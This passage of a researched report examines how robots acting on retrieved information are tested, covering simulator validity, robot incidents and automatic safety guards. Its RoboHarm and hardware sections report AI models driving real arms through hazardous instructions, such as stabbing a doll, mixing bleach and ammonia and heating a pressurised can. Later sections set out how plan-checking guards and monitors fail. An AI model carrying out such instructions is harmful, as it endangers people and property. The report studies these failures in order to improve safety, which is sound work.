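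High correlations should be read with care, because they can come from the way researchers combine results. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates correlations from 16 pairs of methods and tasks together, because four methods per task are too few for stable rankings. The concern is fair, since a simulator that ranked four methods at random would get the whole order right one time in 24. But pooling can hide errors. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, and policy B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time, while the simulator gives 80% and 10% for A and 90% and 20% for B. The simulator ranks the wrong policy first on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.96, because its success rates are high on the easy task and low on the hard one, as in reality. H2RBench also reports rank violation for each task, which would reveal this, and *SimFoundry* (2026) reports both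 measures too. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, as they do when a team is choosing between two good versions of its own robot.

### Good rankings and rare accidents

A simulator can rank policies perfectly by success rate and still not predict dangerous failures, because a success rate counts every failure the same. Suppose two policies each assemble 90% of shelves correctly, but one fails by leaving screws loose and the other sometimes fails by driving a screw through a panel. Even an ideal simulator would score both at 90%.

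Detecting rare accidents also takes many runs. If a policy ruins a panel once in 1,000 jobs, there is an 82% chance that 200 simulated jobs will include no ruined panel. More computing power can solve that problem, but only if the simulator models the cause of the accident. For example, if simulated screws can't pierce simulated panels, the simulator will never show a pierced panel, however many jobs it runs.

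In at least one case, a success rate did not capture damage. GPT-6 Astra beat the trained policies listed for the simulated RoboDojo tasks, but *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that a policy based on the model made several unsafe movements, which damaged hardware and eventually halted the evaluation. The paper's test framework passes each command through a series of guards, one of which limits how far the robot can move in a single action. That limit would prevent a sudden lunge, but not a slow, well-controlled movement based on the wrong manual.

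### Retrieved experience on a real arm

RAAG is a rare case in which researchers tested retrieval itself on hardware. It addresses a physical version of the similarity problem. A recorded movement that picks up a mug at the left edge of a table will close on air if the mug now stands at the right edge, however alike the two pictures look. Li and colleagues therefore search by geometry, using the position and angle of the object relative to the gripper. The search selects the stored moment with the lowest mismatch,

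$$D = D_{\text{relation}} + 0.4 \left(1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{relation}}$ is the difference between the two relative positions and angles, and *A* and *B* are the outlines of the current and the remembered object. The bracket is 0 if the outlines coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. Close to contact, the system also compares detailed images of the gripper and object.

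RAAG takes only the end point of the recorded movement, such as where the gripper was relative to the object when it closed, and transfers it to the object's current position. The VLA still chooses the movements, but RAAG lowers the scores of those that lead away from the end point. The strength of this guidance is 10 × *risk* × *confidence*. Risk is high when the situation is unlike any in which the VLA has succeeded, and confidence is high when *D* is small, so a poor match has less influence.

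In simulation, Li and colleagues compared several ways of using memories with the same VLA. The first column of results covers scenes with changes such as new objects or positions, and the second covers attempts that began where an earlier attempt had failed.

| Use of memory | Altered scenes | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 24.0% | 13.1% |
| The same memory for every task | 9.5% | 3.8% |
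| Replay the movement, without matching geometry | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Replay the movement, matched by geometry | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Guide the VLA, matched by appearance | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Guide the VLA, matched by geometry | 69.6% | 39.1% |

A badly chosen memory was worse than none. Matching memories by geometry instead of appearance helped, but how the robot used the memory mattered more. On altered scenes, guidance scored 23 points higher with geometric matching than with appearance matching, and 48 points higher than replay when both used geometry. A robot may do better with a retrieved goal than with a retrieved procedure. *LEAF* provides weaker evidence for this, since Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better with the cause of a failure than with a detailed repair.

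The simulated results also show that testing a memory only on easy tasks can hide the harm it does. OptimusVLA, another system that retrieves past movements, raised the success rate of the policy π0.5 from 96.9% to 98.6% on the standard LIBERO tasks but lowered it from 85.7% to 83.8% on altered versions of those tasks.

The researchers recorded 120 demonstrations of a person using the real arm to put a printed carrot, banana or orange on a black plate. They trained the VLA on these recordings and used the same recordings as RAAG's memory, so retrieval added no new data. With a black plate, the arm succeeded in 20 of 60 trials without retrieval and 37 of 60 with it. With a white plate, which was not in the recordings, it succeeded in 6 of 60 without retrieval and 34 of 60 with it. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The new colour lowered the VLA's success rate but left the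 geometry unchanged, and RAAG is best suited to this kind of change.

In another test with the carrot, the arm succeeded in 11 of 20 trials without retrieval, 14 with memories from a simulator and 15 with real ones. Li and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that simulated experience can guide a real robot. The evidence is weak, because the three extra successes with simulator memories could easily be luck.

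They compared appearance with geometry only in simulation. In the hardware trials, every memory came from a successful demonstration of the right task, so those trials don't show what a real arm would do with an outdated memory. Geometry would also help little with the shelf. The long screw fits the gripper and reaches the bracket at the right angle, so the match would be excellent.

### Dangerous instructions on real arms

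RoboHarm, a benchmark from the research group Robocurve, tests the next stage, which is whether a model objects to a dangerous instruction. It involves no retrieval, but a retrieval error can turn an ordinary instruction into a dangerous one. For example, "Put the can on the burner" is a sensible step from a soup recipe, but it would be dangerous in one RoboHarm scene, where a can of compressed air is next to the burner.

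The group published its first results on 18 September 2026. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three policies controlling a pair of real arms were each given each of five hazardous instructions 20 times. The 300 trials produced 22 explicit safety refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of them, all in a scene where the instruction amounted to stabbing a baby doll, and GPT-6 Astra made the other two. The third policy, MolmoAct2, is a VLA that cannot refuse in words, so a fairer count is 22 refusals in 200 trials. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97% of its tasks, the figure in the headline of *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026), and Fable attempted 80%.

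GPT-6 Astra completed 60 hazardous tasks and Fable completed 34. MolmoAct2 completed only 6, largely because it was too clumsy. Ranking the policies by success rate would have put the most harmful one first. These are counts of attempts at staged hazards, since the surviving records don't show whether every appliance was live or what every container held.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested directly whether simulation predicts unsafe behaviour by running the same models in a simulated copy of the setup and on the real arms. When six models controlled the position of the grippers, they refused 19% of requests in simulation and 18% of 612 on hardware. When three of the models controlled the joint angles, they refused 31% in simulation and 41% of 252 on hardware. The difference under joint control could be chance, because there were only about 75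 simulated runs, but part of it has a visible cause. GPT-6 Astra refused half of its real toaster trials under joint control because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool, a reason no model gave in simulation.

Simulation worked well here because the test measures a decision that a model usually makes at the start. Of 214 safety refusals on the real arms, only 12 came during the task. Friction and drift can't affect a refusal that comes before the first movement, so this result provides little evidence that simulation can predict accidents that develop during contact.

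The same models refused 73% of the requests when they received them as text. Sun and colleagues found that poor perception, which seemed to explain a similar gap between text and simulation in the toddler experiment, is only part of the problem. They gave the models a list of the objects in the scene. The models refused the can, toaster and power-bank tasks in 172 of 210 samples when asked in writing for a plan, as if controlling a robot. They refused none when they controlled the simulated arms with the same list. On the real arms, Fable read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix the contents in 18 of those 21. The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs in which they agreed to heat the can.

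This suggests that a robot may retrieve a safety note, read it and still take the dangerous action. However, the list only named the objects, and a note that explicitly states the danger might work better.

Poor images make refusal even less likely. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes later Robocurve tests in which models controlling real arms attempted 27% of dangerous tasks with clear camera images and 88% with blurred ones. The 27% is far below the rates in the first RoboHarm run, but the tasks and some of the models were different, so neither figure describes robots in general. The increase with blurring is more informative, because a robot should be more cautious when its lens is dirty.

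### What a short trial can prove

Suppose a robot completes *n* trials without an accident. If the true chance of an accident is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. With any higher accident rate, the chance of seeing at least one accident would have been more than 95%.

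| Trials without an accident | Upper bound, exact | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models in simulation. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks, with perfect scores on a toy piano and an abacus. All the models together succeeded in only five of 90 episodes of putting dishes in a dishwasher. In every navigation episode, the models walked to their goal without moving a package, but ten episodes per model are too few to rule out a collision on one walk in four.

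A single trial provides even less evidence. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra five harmful tasks on a real robot arm, one trial each, and the model completed all five. In one, it rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, although the module was clearly visible to its camera. This proves that the error can happen, but one failure in one trial is compatible, at the same 95% level, with any failure rate above 5% for that task.

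To show that a robot ruins fewer than one job in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 trials without a ruined job. With 20-second tasks like those in RAAG, that would take a week of continuous running, not counting the time to reset scenes. One ruined job in those trials would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 in 10,000.

These bounds account only for chance. In the September run of RoboHarm, GPT-6 Astra stabbed the doll in 17 of 20 trials and refused in at most two. From those trials, one would have concluded that its true refusal rate was below a third. But when Leet and colleagues gave it the same scene and practically the same instruction in their own framework, it refused in most of 20 trials. Something in the setup must have changed its behaviour, and no calculation from the first 20 trials could have predicted that.

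Trials that share a document aren't independent either. If a robot assembles 300 shelves from one manual, the trials test its grip 300 times but its search only once. A single correct search is consistent with a retrieval error rate as high as 95%.

Testers can run 300 separate searches and still learn little about what happens after a bad one. If 5% return the wrong item, only about 15 of the 300 jobs test how the robot handles it. Even if none of those 15 causes damage, the chance that a wrong item leads to damage could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Supplying the wrong item on purpose in all 300 jobs would lower that bound to 1% if none caused damage, but the testers would need 300 shelves they could risk ruining.

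## Records from machines in service

Robots in service can do far more jobs than a laboratory can run, so their records could eventually reveal rare accidents that short trials miss. So far, incident databases, regulators' files and news reports appear to contain no case in which a robot caused harm because it retrieved the wrong manual, rule or memory. The closest well-documented cases involve self-driving cars that acted on incorrect information about their surroundings.

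### Why the absence of cases is weak evidence

Few robots that act on retrieved information are in service. Most of the retrieval systems described in earlier sections are research prototypes, and many have run only in simulation.

A clean record can still put a limit on the accident rate, but only if accidents become public. Suppose robots have done *n* jobs, each with a probability *p* of an accident caused by a retrieval error, and a share *s* of those accidents reaches a public record that identifies the cause. If no such record exists, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about

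$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

If robots have done 100,000 jobs with no publicly reported accident caused by a retrieval error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such accidents is 3 in 100,000 jobs, assuming every accident becomes public with its cause. If only one in a hundred does, the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. Nobody seems to have published either the number of jobs done by robots that use retrieval or the share of their accidents that become public with a cause.

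The share *s* is probably small. In the shelf example, the owner would find a hole in the panel and might complain that the robot drives screws too deep. To trace the hole to the manual, an investigator would need the robot's search log and would have to know that a newer manual existed. The manufacturer holds the log and has little reason to publish it.

Causes remain vague even for self-driving cars, although companies report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, but it is blank in both the June and July versions of *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a fault in Waymo's robotaxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)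 that federal monitoring of automated vehicles needs improvement.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hired two firms after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the accident from their two reports, though the technical one is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

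News coverage also needs to be read with care. Luu read five stories about the Quinn Emanuel report and suspected that four of the writers had not read it. Press summaries of Exponent's findings do agree with the recall notice Cruise filed on the technical sequence, but the two sources are not fully independent, because Cruise paid for Exponent's work and wrote the notice.

The sequence below combines Carrier Management (2024) with Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024):

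1. A human driver in the next lane, one car length ahead, hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
2. The Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. It slowed slightly and hit her a fraction of a second later.
3. The woman fell, and most of her body except her legs dropped out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.
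4. The software classified the impact as a side collision, although it was frontal.
5. That classification led the car to pull over instead of staying where it was, with the woman underneath.

According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, the car moved about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h, which takes less than two seconds.

The car's response was stored in advance. In the recall notice published by NHTSA, Cruise explained that the car's behaviour after a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise said the fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

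The car mislabeled the situation and selected its response using that label. It did not search a store of documents or memories, so this was not a retrieval error in the sense used here. The nearest equivalent is a grounding error. A robot that looked up "procedure after a side collision" in a perfect manual would have done the same thing.

The car lacked an adequate check before it moved again. It had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of it, and after the impact it could no longer locate her. Losing track of her should have kept it stationary, however it had classified the collision. According to the report, as quoted by IoT World Today, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

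Such a check would sometimes be wrong. A pedestrian might step behind a van just as another car clips the robotaxi, and the robotaxi would then block the lane for no reason. But the check would run only after collisions, which are rare, so it would produce few false alarms. Each one would cause some delay and some risk of a second crash, while the error the check is meant to prevent can kill someone. The car also had time to run the check, because it had already stopped.

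People did not provide a useful second check. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening.

How much anyone can learn from public records also depends on what companies disclose after an accident. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. An account without the dragging would describe a collision that the car could hardly have avoided, and would leave out the car's mistaken response.

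### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes

In a less harmful series of incidents in 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The table takes the spring events from Waymo's recall filing and the autumn events from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
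|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six separate events | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed lanes 11 times, three of them on the last day | California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

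The spring recall was a software update. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three more cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in the week before the ban, and that another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The ban, ordered by the DMV, took effect on 11 November and remains in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), including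 Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

Waymo had not found a final remedy for the closed-lane problem when Rivers wrote on 30 November. Its interim measure is to keep the cars off freeways. This resembles the simplest check, which is to refuse a whole class of actions until the fault is understood.

In its spring filing, Waymo attributed the entries into closed lanes to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It did not blame outdated map data, which could also cause a car to drive into a closed lane. The faults it described are in decision and perception, so the public evidence does not support calling the entries retrieval errors.

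Stored information might still have contributed. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and part of the remedy was to change operations to better identify planned construction zones. With an accurate list of closures, a car might have avoided the ramps even if its cameras missed the signs, but that doesn't show that a faulty list caused the error. In a separate recall over flooded roads, Waymo did use stored data as a safety measure. According to NHTSA, it tightened weather restrictions and updated the cars' maps as an interim remedy.

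Waymo's wording is also so broad that it could hide a retrieval error. If a car's map lacked a closure and its cameras then missed the cones, "failing to recognize the construction zone" would describe the result accurately. A reader of the filing could not tell whether the better remedy was a new map or a better camera model.

The entries came in groups, with seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so one flaw can cause failures across a fleet. If cars shared memories, as the warehouse robots in *Industrial ReMEmbR* do, one car's mistake could protect the others. But the first car must detect its mistake before it can store a useful warning, and if it wrongly classifies the lane as open, it may share that instead.

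A second recall in November involved a different kind of lost information. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Apparently the car did not retain the instruction once it could no longer see the officer. The Cruise car had a similar difficulty with a pedestrian it could no longer see. In both cases, an older observation was more useful than the newest one, so always trusting the latest sensor reading can't solve the problem of outdated records.

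Waymo had completed the update for hand signals by 6 November, before it filed the recall. It can take longer to find out whether an update works. NHTSA is also examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Incidents and crash rates

A list of incidents makes any large fleet look dangerous. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives that distance as 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, or roughly 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

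This is the company's own comparison, but the IIHS obtained a similar result. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

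There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, at least on city streets. It is less clear how far this applies to freeways. Waymo stated on an earlier version of its safety page that its benchmarks were for human drivers on surface streets, so they did not cover the roads where the construction entries occurred.

An entry into a closed lane also doesn't count as an injury crash unless it injures someone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries. Even if the entries are treated as independent trials, which they weren't fully, that record is consistent with a collision in as many as 24% of entries. The car can correct its mistake by leaving the lane before it hits anything, but hitting a worker is irreversible. The DMV cited the workers, vehicles and equipment in the zones when it called the freeway operations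 an "imminent hazard", so it acted on possible harm rather than on injuries that had already happened.

A crash rate also combines crashes with different causes, so the overall comparison would be the same whether or not two of the roughly 185 injury crashes had begun with an outdated map. A low rate is a good reason to prefer the car to an average human driver on the streets in the comparison, but it doesn't measure how the car behaves when its stored information is wrong.

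### A Mars rover route checked before it was sent

NASA's Perseverance rover acted on stored information after several checks. NASA reports that on 8 and 10 December 2025 the rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another planet. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude to plan the routes, which totalled roughly 400 metres.

The planning material came from orbit and, according to R&D World, consisted of images from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and digital models of the ground's elevation. Claude wrote waypoints, the points where the rover takes up a new instruction, in the same command language that human planners use. Human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards, according to Tech Briefs.

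The engineers then ran the waypoints through the simulation they use every day for Perseverance. It modelled over 500,000 variables to project the rover's position along the route and predict hazards, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The engineers already checked routes drawn by people this way, so they could hold the AI-planned route to the same standard.

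The engineers also reviewed the plans themselves and made only minor changes. In one of these, Anthropic reports, they divided part of the route more finely after ground-level photographs, which Claude did not have, showed the sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly. JPL, however, states that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. The two accounts could both be true if planners draw a route mainly from orbital data and consult ground images when they review it, but neither confirms this.

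The ripples matter because the correction came from a source the planner had not used. A simulation with half a million variables still can't predict problems caused by sand that its model leaves out.

The engineers had to finish checking the plan before the rover moved because Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, and a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. If the rover began to slip, a driver on Earth would see it 12.5 minutes late, and a command to stop would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive.

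A parked rover loses working time but is seldom endangered by waiting, while a wrong move can end its mission. The Spirit rover became stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, the delay *c* is small compared with the loss *L*, so even a slow check that rarely finds an error can be worth running.

Both drives succeeded, but two successes alone are very little evidence of reliability, since they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%. The available accounts come mainly from the organisations that ran the demonstration, and they omit the number of changes and the hours of review. They support the claim that the procedure is workable, but don't establish what share of errors it catches.

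A car on a freeway could not follow the procedure at each decision, because at 105 km/h it covers about 29 metres every second, and stopping to check can itself cause a crash. Its operators have to do the slow checks beforehand, such as verifying the list of closures, and leave the fast ones to the car. The robot with the shelf is more like the rover, since nothing gets worse while the carton stays closed.

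## Trials of automatic checks before action

Before opening the carton, the robot can check that it has the right manual. Software can also stop a mistake after the planner writes its steps, just before the arm moves, or between steps by inspecting the result of the last one. These checks use different information, so each can catch errors that the others miss.

### Checking the retrieved item

A program can test five properties of a retrieved item: its source, its date, its scope, its agreement with other items, and whether it is valid in the present situation.

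The old shelf manual would pass several of these checks. A source check would accept it because it comes from the manufacturer. A date check would reject it only if the store held a newer manual, and nobody has added one. Checking for agreement doesn't help if the only other copies are the same file posted by retailers. The conflict rules that Ma and colleagues tested can separate "on" from "off", but they don't help here because the copies all say the same thing.

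Checks on scope and present validity can catch the error by comparing the manual with the version number on the carton or the measured thickness of the panel. But these checks work only if the manual gives the version or thickness in a form a program can compare, and many manuals give such details only in a drawing.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that records some of this information automatically. Thea lets a language model control a robot by calling tools such as "navigate to" or "pick up". It keeps a graph of known objects, with each one's position, a picture and the time the robot last saw it, and gives the model a fresh summary before every decision. When the robot picks up a cup, Thea removes the cup from its old place in the graph only after a separate evaluator has confirmed the pickup. The time stamps can help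 the model spot an outdated location, but it still has to decide whether to look again. The experiments tested Thea as a whole, so it is unclear how much the time stamps help.

### Rules that a program can apply to a plan

A program can check a plan only against precise rules. Many systems write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For the shelf, an engineer could write

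$$\neg\,\text{drive} \;\; \mathcal{U} \;\; \text{measure}$$

where ¬ means "not" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". The robot must not drive a screw until it has measured the panel. To apply the rule, the program keeps track of one of three states, "waiting", "satisfied" or "violated", and reads the plan from the beginning. A "measure" step changes "waiting" to "satisfied", a "drive" step changes it to "violated", and any other step leaves it alone. The plan passes if it ends in "satisfied".

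This check is exact and takes almost no time. But it tests only the order of the steps, so a robot could measure the panel at 16 mm, drive in a 40 mm screw and still obey the rule.

Writing such rules for every room by hand would be slow. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, automate this with a system called RoboGuard, which works as follows:

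1. Before the robot starts, a designer supplies safety rules in plain English, such as "do not harm humans", and a list of the robot's commands.
2. While the robot works, RoboGuard receives its current map as a graph of places and objects.
3. A language model applies each rule to the map and writes the result in temporal logic. If the map shows a ladder in a doorway, for example, it might forbid the robot to drive through. This model never receives the user's request.
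4. A program joins the formulas with "and" and runs the planner's steps through them.
5. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does satisfy them.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner in and around office buildings. They used deliberate misuse as a worst case, so nearly all the plans were dangerous. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5% without harming performance on safe plans.

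Accidental errors would rarely make such a high share of plans unsafe, so these figures don't predict how many retrieval errors RoboGuard would catch. The more general result is a proof that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, however bad the planner's proposal. As Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge, the proof covers only the formulas. If the map lacks the ladder, or the language model misinterprets a rule, the robot can satisfy every formula and still hit the ladder.

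RoboGuard does not read the retrieved manual, so errors in the manual cannot mislead it. It does rely on the same map as the planner, so an outdated map can mislead both. RoboGuard would probably also miss the error in the shelf example, because a map of places and objects does not record the thickness of a panel.

### Preconditions and rehearsal

Information that a search misses is hard to detect because the resulting plan looks complete. Symbolic preconditions are one of the few checks that can reveal the omission. A precondition is a fact that must be true before an action, and an effect is a fact that the action makes true. If "wipe the pump" has the precondition "the casing is cool", a program can reject a plan that skips the step with that effect, even if the search missed the note about cooling.

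*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to examine plans from 13 language models in 942 household scenarios. The program starts with a list of facts about the room and updates it after each action in the plan. If an action's precondition is false, the program checks whether the planner left out a necessary step, such as unwrapping foil before using the microwave, or put it too late in the plan. It also detects actions that use the wrong type of object.

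The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a plan that ran successfully 44.7% of the time. Newer models may do much better. The models were particularly weak at stating the preconditions and effects of actions, which is a reason not to let a planner write the rules used to check its own plans. Son and colleagues assumed that the basic rules of their simulated world were correct, but on a working robot, somebody has to write the precondition about the casing, and the robot needs a thermometer to test it.

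The facts used in a check can also become corrupted. In *Safety Control of Service Robots with LLMs and Embodied Knowledge Graphs* (Qi, Kyebambo and colleagues, 2024), a language model turns each plan into database queries that check whether the objects are available, where they are, and how large and heavy they are. The system then updates the database from the robot's task logs, whether or not the plan passed. If a log records the wrong location for a mug, the system can end up checking the next plan against that location.

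Going through a plan symbol by symbol is a simple form of rehearsal. A physics simulator adds shapes and forces, so it can show that the arm can't reach a bracket or that a half-built shelf will tip over. JPL's engineers rehearsed the Mars rover's route this way. But the simulator needs correct dimensions. If it takes the panel's thickness from the old manual, the long screw will appear to fit. With the real panel's measurements, it could show the point coming through, but only if it can simulate a screw piercing a panel.

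### Guards that look things up

A second model can also review the plan. *SafeMind* (2025) presents an agent that reviews the request, the plan and each action. It searches a store of 300 safety rules, such as keeping electronic devices away from water, and a smaller model discards the rules that don't apply. In tests with written tasks and generated pictures, the agent obeyed the relevant safety constraints 71.9% of the time. The best of five other agents, using the same planning model (GPT-4o), did so 47.4% of the time.

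The agent did not become safer just by refusing tasks. In scenes with a hidden hazard, it avoided the hazard 72.8% of the time, and 59.8% of the time it also finished the task. The figures for ReAct, the safest of the other agents overall, were 42.2% and 20.2%. However, the 300 rules came from tasks in the same benchmark, so the store was unusually well suited to the test, and a store for household use would have more gaps.

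*RoboSafe* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, December 2025) goes further by letting the guard add to its own store. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guard and makes two checks before each action.

The backward check compares the robot's recent actions with requirements that the guard inferred from the instruction. Some requirements are that one action come before another, such as removing a fork before starting the microwave. Others are that one action follow another immediately or within a set number of steps, such as turning off a stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot violates a requirement, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.

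The forward check concerns the next action. The guard lists the visible objects and their properties, then retrieves the three most relevant cases from its memory. It ranks them by

$$S = w\,(0.6\,S_{\text{action}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{context}})$$

where $S_{\text{action}}$ is the cosine similarity between the two actions and $S_{\text{context}}$ that between the situations. The weight *w* favours whichever label, "benign" or "risky", is rarer in the memory. Using these cases as examples, the guard writes short tests in computer code, such as whether the robot is holding a knife. If any test detects a risk, RoboSafe blocks the action.

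The main experiments used three GPT-4o agents in a simulated home. The table shows averages across the three agents, with two other guards for comparison. AgentSpec applies human-written rules, while ThinkSafe uses a model to review each action.

| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
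| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

The paper's headline result is a 36.8% reduction in "risk occurrence" compared with leading alternatives. The paper does not show the calculation, but the figure matches the relative drop from ThinkSafe's 7.56% to RoboSafe's 4.78%, a difference of 2.78 percentage points. With one of the three agents, ThinkSafe let slightly fewer hazardous tasks through than RoboSafe did.

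RoboSafe's main advantage over ThinkSafe is that it raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are hazardous, the same share as the errors in the earlier base-rate example. At these rates, both guards would stop about nine in ten of the hazardous tasks that the agent would otherwise have carried out, but RoboSafe would spoil about 70 safe tasks and ThinkSafe about 710.

The backward check was less successful. On longer tasks where step order matters, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10.0% without a guard to 36.7%, so most plans were still unsafe. Wang and colleagues also tried RoboSafe on a small real arm. It stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure, but two demonstrations are little evidence of reliability.

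### How a guard can inherit the fault

RoboSafe retrieves its safety knowledge by similarity, so it can make the same errors it is supposed to catch. The closest case in its memory may come from a kitchen that looks the same but has a different kind of stove. The memory also starts with only eight examples, so the relevant case may be missing, particularly early on.

RoboSafe can also store bad judgments as examples, because it saves a new case whenever the guard's code runs without errors, even if the code tested the wrong thing. Suppose a can of compressed air stands half hidden behind a pan. The guard misses the can, writes a test for metal cutlery, finds none and lets the robot light the burner. Because the code ran, RoboSafe saves the case. The next time a can stands behind that pan, the search is likely to return this case as an example of how to judge the scene.

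The weight *w* offers some protection because it makes the search favour risky cases, which are usually outnumbered by harmless ones. But the search also favours any case that the guard wrongly labelled as risky, so the same false alarm could recur.

RoboSafe's guard can still retrieve the right safety case when the planner retrieves the wrong shelf manual, because the two search different stores with different queries. They are more likely to fail together when they depend on the same camera or when their embeddings lose the same detail. A designer could reduce this risk by giving the guard a separate sensor and storing a case only after something other than the guard has confirmed the outcome.

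### Limits on the movement itself

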